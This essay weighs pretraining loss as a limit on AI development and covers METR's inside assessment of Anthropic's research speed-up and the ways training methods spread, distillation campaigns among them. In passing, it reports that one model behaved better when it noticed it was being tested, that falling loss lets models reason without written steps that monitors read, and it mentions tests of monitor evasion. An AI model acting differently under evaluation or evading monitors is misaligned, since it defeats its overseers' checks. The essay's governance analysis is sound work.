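loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so OpenAI calls its figures "log-perplexity". With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Prediction is also equivalent to compression, because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model gives it a higher probability. Pachocki regards most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

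OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was not much better on this measure, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out. The loss then fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

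Anthropic's curve also steepens, though less sharply. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the fullest account. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.279 in February 2025. The company's 2026 models range from 0.250 in April to 0.225 for an internal model in November. Loss therefore fell by about 0.018 a year in the early period and 0.043 a year in the later one.

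This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's, because the companies used different test texts, and some text is easier to predict. Their tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also differ. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 90 units on the same passage. If one tokeniser cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90, and if the other cuts it into 80, the loss per token is 1.13. A change of tokeniser can also distort a single company's curve. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. The blog also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the curve's shape, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The blog's author doubts that an artefact explains the bend, and thinks the path within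 one family of models matters most at first.

Outsiders can't tell from a fall in loss how much the algorithms improved. The curve Reflection AI fitted for Beam, L = aC^b + c, roughly illustrates the problem. Suppose the exponent b is −0.093, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small transformers, and the floor c is 0.3. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would then take 18 times as much effective compute. With a floor of 0.5, it would take 110 times as much. If OpenAI also used ten times as many physical FLOP, better algorithms would account for a factor of 1.8 with the lower floor and 11 with the higher one. These inputs are guesses, but outsiders have little other information to use.

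gw makes the same point without the arithmetic. On that account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research and used compute that had been accumulating in the meantime. The loss would fall steeply even if nobody's research had sped up. gw offers this as the explanation to beat rather than as established fact, which seems fair.

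### The case for a limit on loss

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

Limiting loss has a large advantage over counting FLOP because it covers algorithmic gains without anyone having to know what they are. A secret optimiser, a new architecture and a better data filter all lower the loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency. Kaplan also thinks loss is a better measure than compute. According to 机器之心, he writes that algorithmic progress has come to dominate the growth in capability, and his colleague Sam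 McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

Loss also stays useful longer than most benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 and then stopped being informative, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Loss has no such limit in sight. It covers a wide range of abilities in one number, including some that nobody has thought to test. A developer knows the loss before reinforcement learning begins and so still has time to stop.

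OpenAI's record partly supports the idea of early warning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the 2026 rate of improvement, the next model would enter that range in early 2027. Pachocki also thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in 2027, and regulators would want warning of them.

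Perhaps the best argument for basing the limit on loss concerns monitoring. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the intermediate steps the models write down. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing any steps. Loss is therefore directly related to the danger the limit is meant to contain.

The weakness of tracking loss is that a fall is a sign that new capabilities are likely, but gives little indication of which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

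### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has three objections to it as a limit, and the most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. To show this he compares loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 gives:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
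|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
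| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, a limit of 0.24 at Anthropic in 2026 would have stopped the August model but not Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher.

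This seems to me a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone. But by Kaplan's own summary, Pachocki's limits would rest on "loss and other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they appear in the exchange.

Kaplan also invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of its data drift away from that of the test. The model could still be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing, whereas to get a lower capability score it has to sell a worse product or lie. This argument is weaker for internal models than for models on sale, because a company could run the tests before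 the last round of reinforcement learning.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intense training can turn a flaw in any one of them into bad behaviour. As evidence he cites an automated audit of four models that went through later training together, in which lower scores mean better behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, 2.67.

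The evidence is limited to four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to the test. Kaplan also accepts OpenAI's finding about unwritten reasoning, but he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

Whoever is right about the danger, a limit on loss would shift effort from the part of training that has a published number to a part that has none. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that developers could use the wait to look for better training methods. A limit could then hold back finished models while gains accumulate without outsiders seeing them, much as gains from two years of research seem to have done before Spud.

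Instead of a single limit, Kaplan wants several measures. Loss would remain as an early warning, alongside a capability index applied after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Companies would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it in research. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight.

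### When loss and capability indices disagree

A capability index isn't a neutral way to decide between these positions. Epoch AI's public index grew out of the combined scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders can't rerun the internal benchmarks. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.

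The two kinds of measure have also shown progress speeding up at different times. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models became far more capable while its loss barely changed, so someone tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. In 2026 its loss fell several times faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index, so the index alone would not have revealed the change in pretraining.

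On 5 December, METR researchers offered a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a benchmark answer may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a model can improve on one measure without improving equally on the other. METR describes the note as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research.

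### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can avoid some of this guesswork if a company gives them inside access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined in much more depth how Anthropic does its research.

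Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data it saw included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

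METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The calculation it could publish uses AECI scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

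Mowshowitz observes that with public models alone, one could still explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, but that this explanation fails once unreleased internal models are included. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR's own figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which is consistent with this explanation. But METR suggests other reasons for the gap, such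 as Anthropic tuning its models less to benchmarks. We can't tell from the public scores whether Anthropic adopted one powerful method late or has sped up its research generally.

Some of the evidence METR saw might help settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not allowed to discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

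Full access did not produce certainty either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it. Secrecy is therefore only part of the difficulty, since a company can have all the data on its own progress and still not know the rate to within a factor of two.

### Evidence that gives the gain away

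A company can tell a regulator that it owns 100,000 chips without giving any of them up. It is much harder to provide evidence of a better algorithm without revealing the algorithm itself.

A rival that learns a gain exists knows that the search for it is worth funding, and details help even more by showing where to look. Suppose a developer reports that a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP and 6 at 10^24. A rival can infer that the method changes how quickly loss falls with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that most component changes don't do this, so the rival might start with the overall architecture or the ratio of data to parameters. If the developer also names the month its experiments improved, the rival can check whom it had hired by then and what its researchers had stopped publishing.

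A loss figure reveals relatively little about the method behind it, since many different methods can produce the same number. Even so, Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's figures took some consideration because they show competitors where the company stands. METR's material was far more specific, and Anthropic withheld most of it. Commercial self-interest is an obvious motive, but the safety argument for withholding also has some merit. If AI is advancing too fast, a public report that helps five other companies catch up makes the problem worse.

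Confidential access partly solves this problem, and METR now gets it on better terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different part of the company's August report for METR. Anthropic could veto that review's publication altogether, though it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, though readers still have to trust METR about the rest.

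A government could demand more information. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. An agency that collected such information from every leading company would see more than any one of them, but it would also become the best target for anyone trying to steal algorithms.

### Four instruments compared

A regulator might also ask companies for the efficiency measurements they already make. Reflection AI calculated a compute-equivalent gain for each change it considered for Beam, and other developers presumably do something similar. A more ambitious rule could require a company to retrain the previous year's recipe each year with a fixed amount of compute and report how much less compute the current recipe needs to match it. This comes closest to measuring algorithmic efficiency directly. But the company would choose and tune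 the baseline, and if a high figure brought extra duties, it would have a reason to tune the old recipe unusually well so that the reported gain was smaller.

Summaries that companies write about themselves can rest on weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about how much its models helped with research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report had not established this, and asked for measures that would give earlier warning.

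In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company considered it plausible that it had passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the company might be to a factor of 2.

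| Instrument | What it can show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability indices | The combined effect of all training on models that someone has tested | Methods not yet in a tested model, and whether compute, data or algorithms caused a rise |
| Pretraining loss | Better pretraining, before a model is finished and without naming the method | Reinforcement learning and inference methods, the share due to extra compute, and deliberate worsening of the score |
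| Disclosure of efficiency measurements | The gain from a particular change, or from a year of changes | Gains that the company leaves out or can't express as a multiplier, and savings that appear only at larger scale |
| Evaluators inside companies | Unreleased models, failed and successful experiments, and the reasoning behind decisions | Companies that don't admit them, and evidence that even insiders can't interpret |

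The evaluators look like the most valuable of the four because they can check the other three. They could rerun a loss measurement, test an unreleased model, or ask why a company chose a strange baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having evaluators, according to 机器之心. Publishing loss takes far fewer resources and would be sensible for every leading developer, provided that nobody treats a flat line as proof that progress has stopped.

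All four require a developer that is already known and that cooperates to some extent, even if only by releasing a model. Infrared images and electricity records offer some chance of finding an undeclared computing site, but a group that discovers a better training method and keeps it secret produces no comparable signal.

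## How techniques spread between developers

A developer with a better training method has an advantage only while the method stays secret. Competitors can often read about it, and they can also hire someone who knows it, steal the documents, train on the finished model's answers or work the method out for themselves.

Algorithms, unlike chips, are not rivalrous. The economist Paul Romer explained in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) that a method is a set of instructions, and following instructions does not use them up. The Chinchilla rule works as well for the hundredth developer as for the first. Excludability, the ability to keep others from using a method, is a separate matter and depends a good deal on law and technology. A company can largely exclude others from an idea while it is only on the company's servers, but can lose that ability entirely within a week.

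Patent and trade secret law offer limited protection for algorithms. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, and then has no easy way to check whether a competitor's training code uses it. Google has held an American patent on the transformer since 2019, yet nearly every AI company builds transformers. Trade secret law doesn't require publication, but it protects a secret only against people who obtain it improperly, so a competitor that finds the same method independently may use it.

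### Publication

Even a published idea can spread slowly. Researchers described the basic form of mixture of experts in 1991. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version for large language models, and Google followed it with versions for transformers in June 2020 and January 2021. Yet the first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to popularize the design was Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023. After Mixtral, the timeline in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists DeepSeek V2 in May 2024, DeepSeek V3 that December, Qwen3 in April 2025, and Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The largest model in each of these releases uses mixture of experts.

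This delay of nearly seven years came mostly from technical difficulty and limited compute rather than secrecy. Early versions tended to become unstable during training, and experts spread over many chips have to exchange data constantly. The gain also grows with scale, so for several years only a few companies had enough compute to make the technique worthwhile.

The optimiser Muon spread much faster. Keller Jordan described it in a blog post in December 2024, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published tests on larger models in February 2025. In July, seven months after the blog post, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon and one of the largest open models in the world. A developer can swap an optimiser without redesigning the rest of the system, and can try it on a small model first.

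Leading companies have since become much more selective about what they publish. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design, data sources and training compute. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers now had to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

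The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers also revised their questions between editions. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves in late 2026 but did not describe the methods behind them.

Most detailed accounts of how to train a large model now come from developers who are behind the leaders. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Reflection AI all publish long technical reports. Openness is probably rational for these developers, since it brings them attention and outside help and loses them little to competitors who are already ahead. Because followers do most of the detailed publishing, a method the leaders invent and keep secret usually becomes public when another developer finds it.

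### Released weights and technical reports

When a company releases a model's weights, it also reveals the design, because software can't run the model without knowing how many layers it has, how many experts each layer contains and how the router chooses among them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and sends each token to 8 of them, plus one expert that every token uses. Kimi K2 kept most of DeepSeek's design and raised the number of experts to 384. Reflection AI's Beam also has 256 experts and uses 8. This doesn't prove copying, but Reflection AI could have read those numbers from DeepSeek's released model.

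The weights show much less about how the developer trained the model. They don't contain the text it learned from, the filters that selected that text, or the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Lambert therefore distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Some researchers credit data with a large part of recent efficiency gains, so developers may be leaving out the more valuable part. Olmo 3 and Apertus do come with their data, but neither is close to the frontier.

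Technical reports usually give the learning rate, the number of training tokens and the order of the training stages, but they seldom describe what failed. DeepSeek's report on R1, its first widely used reasoning model, was unusual in including a section on unsuccessful attempts, which saved readers from repeating two expensive experiments.

### Researchers who change employers

Three people wrote Google's January 2021 paper on mixture of experts, and all three later left the company. William Fedus and Barret Zoph went to OpenAI. Zoph later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI and returned to Google in August 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. All three legally took with them years of experience in getting such models to train properly.

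Most of the leading American companies are in California, which has treated agreements not to compete with a former employer as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as for someone who sells a business. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements that an employee signed in another state. California courts have also refused to block a move merely because the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets. A researcher can therefore leave one laboratory and immediately join its closest rival, and may take general skill and experience but not documents or specific secrets. General experience is hard to distinguish from a specific secret when the secret is something like "don't bother with that method above a certain size".

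Some evidence suggests that non-compete law affects how often workers change employers. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Other places let employers restrict such moves more than California does. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, during which they were paid but could not work for a rival. Chinese law also allows non-competes of up to two years if the former employer pays compensation.

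Competition for researchers intensified in the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how typical such offers were. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told colleagues that Meta's recruiting felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". In a memo to Meta employees, Mark Zuckerberg named eleven recruits and listed what each had built elsewhere. He credited one, Trapit Bansal, with pioneering work on the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning models.

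There is little data on how often researchers move between developers. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers from public profiles, reported in 2025 that 80% of people Anthropic had hired were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. These figures cover more than the few people who know a company's most valuable methods, and they predate Meta's recruiting drive. But if a company loses 20% to 36% of its new staff within two years, and some of them join direct competitors, it can't expect to keep a method that many of its staff know to itself for long.

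Companies have found it difficult to use the courts to stop engineers from taking techniques to competitors. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's engineers to obtain trade secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had described misconduct by some former employees, but no facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets or had used any. xAI had more success against one engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files. Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts can act when there is evidence of copied files, but it is much harder to prove that an engineer took a technique from memory.

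### Theft

The best-documented prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding copied thousands of confidential pages between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. Google discovered the copying only at the end of 2023. The secrets mostly concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, rather than methods for training models. The case therefore shows how an insider can take knowledge out of a company, but it is only indirect evidence about algorithms. The verdict came almost four years after the copying began, and although prison may deter other engineers, a court cannot take back knowledge that the recipients have already gained.

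Security breaches can expose information about algorithms. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from discussions about the design of its technology, but hadn't reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker had no link to a foreign government and hadn't taken customer data.

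Weights and methods need different protection. Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, and a company can watch for a file that size leaving its network. A better learning rate, or the news that some architecture works at scale, fits in a chat message. A company can restrict such knowledge to fewer people, but this slows its own progress because researchers work faster when they know what their colleagues have tried.

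### Distillation

A competitor can benefit from a method without learning it. Through distillation, its own model (the student) can acquire some of the ability that a stronger model (the teacher) gained from its developer's compute and research, while the teacher's optimiser, architecture and data stay secret.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported using R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and training smaller open models on them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult school mathematics competition at the first attempt. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. At least for a small model, learning from a stronger model's outputs worked better than reinforcement learning and took less compute.

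Developers routinely distil their own models. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model against the owner's terms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation and defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another.

The first detailed accusation of 2026 came in February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

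*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic then accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger number of exchanges, 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

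The American government backed the accusations on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign, active since early July, to extract the model reasoning it hides from users. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

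The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese government has warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

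Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees. SCSP thinks the important distinction is authorisation, meaning whether a developer used deception to get around a restriction. That is a sensible legal test, but it doesn't measure how much capability moved from one model to another.

It is hard to tell how much spread through distillation. SCSP stresses that the exchange counts are allegations by the companies concerned that nobody has independently verified. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their effect. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train its own small models, so this campaign alone can hardly explain the company's success.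 MiniMax's alleged 13 million are about sixteen times those 800,000 examples, enough to matter a great deal if the exchanges were good.

The government's advisory also lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list can't be accurate as written, because several of those models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, and R1 itself dates from January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both.

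Anthropic argues that the rapid improvement of Chinese models doesn't show that export controls have failed or that clever engineering has made up for missing chips. It says much of the improvement came from distilling American models, and that distillation at this scale itself takes advanced chips. Anthropic has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in this reading. But it is plausible that much of the improvement came from American models, which is a reason not to treat every cheap Chinese model as evidence of a new algorithm.

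Distillation is also easier to restrict than most of the other channels, because the student's developer needs access to the teacher. The teacher's developer can close accounts or keep its best model off the market. But it can't cut off access to a model with open weights, and a company that sells access to hundreds of millions of people will always have some unwanted customers.

### From o1 to R1

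On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think in steps, and it published a chart showing that performance rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Many outside researchers guessed that o1 relied on an elaborate technique, such as a search through a tree of possible steps or a second model that graded each step.

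DeepSeek tried both of those ideas and reported that neither worked well for it. What did work was plain reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem with each other:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1. Training with it raised accuracy on the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, roughly the level of OpenAI's early model, without any worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

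DeepSeek released R1 with its report on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Moonshot announced its own reasoning model the same day. Both used similar recipes, without tree search or step-by-step grading. Such coincidences are common in the history of science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They usually happen when the ingredients are already available. By 2024 several laboratories had strong base models, a suitable algorithm and plenty of mathematics problems with known answers.

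OpenAI's announcement showed other developers the only thing they still needed to know, that the approach worked. A company that doesn't know this has to weigh one expensive idea against many others. Once it knows, it can assign its best people to the problem and continue after the first failures. OpenAI could hardly have sold the product without revealing that the approach worked.

R1 may not be a pure case of rediscovery, since the American agencies allege that DeepSeek was distilling by late 2024. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs but accepts that web text contains some of them. Still, the method works without a teacher model. Within days of the release, a group at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model on a number puzzle for about $30 of computing time. The technique then spread faster than mixture of experts had. By August 2025, Alibaba, MiniMax,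 Z.AI and OpenAI had all released open-weight reasoning models.

### Knowledge that papers leave out

Older studies of how science spreads give some reason to think that secrecy can still be useful despite all of these channels. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with one that already had a working laser, and some that had such contact still failed. The articles lacked what researchers call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use without being able to write it all down.

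Training a large model takes plenty of practical know-how. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, an attempt to match GPT-3, along with the team's logbook. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design two years earlier, so Meta already knew the architecture. The logbook is mostly about crashes. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the loss shot up, the engineers relied largely on judgement as they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier saved copy of the model. OPT-175B was still somewhat weaker than GPT-3 on many tests. Such know-how does eventually spread. Pilz and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and that in 2022 Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

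If methods spread instantly and completely, developers could not differ as much as they do in the compute they need for a given capability, which is up to 61-fold according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure the leaders' advantage is to find when a leading company first released a model as good as a follower's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier models had comparable lags on the day of their release: 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and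 95 for Kimi K3.

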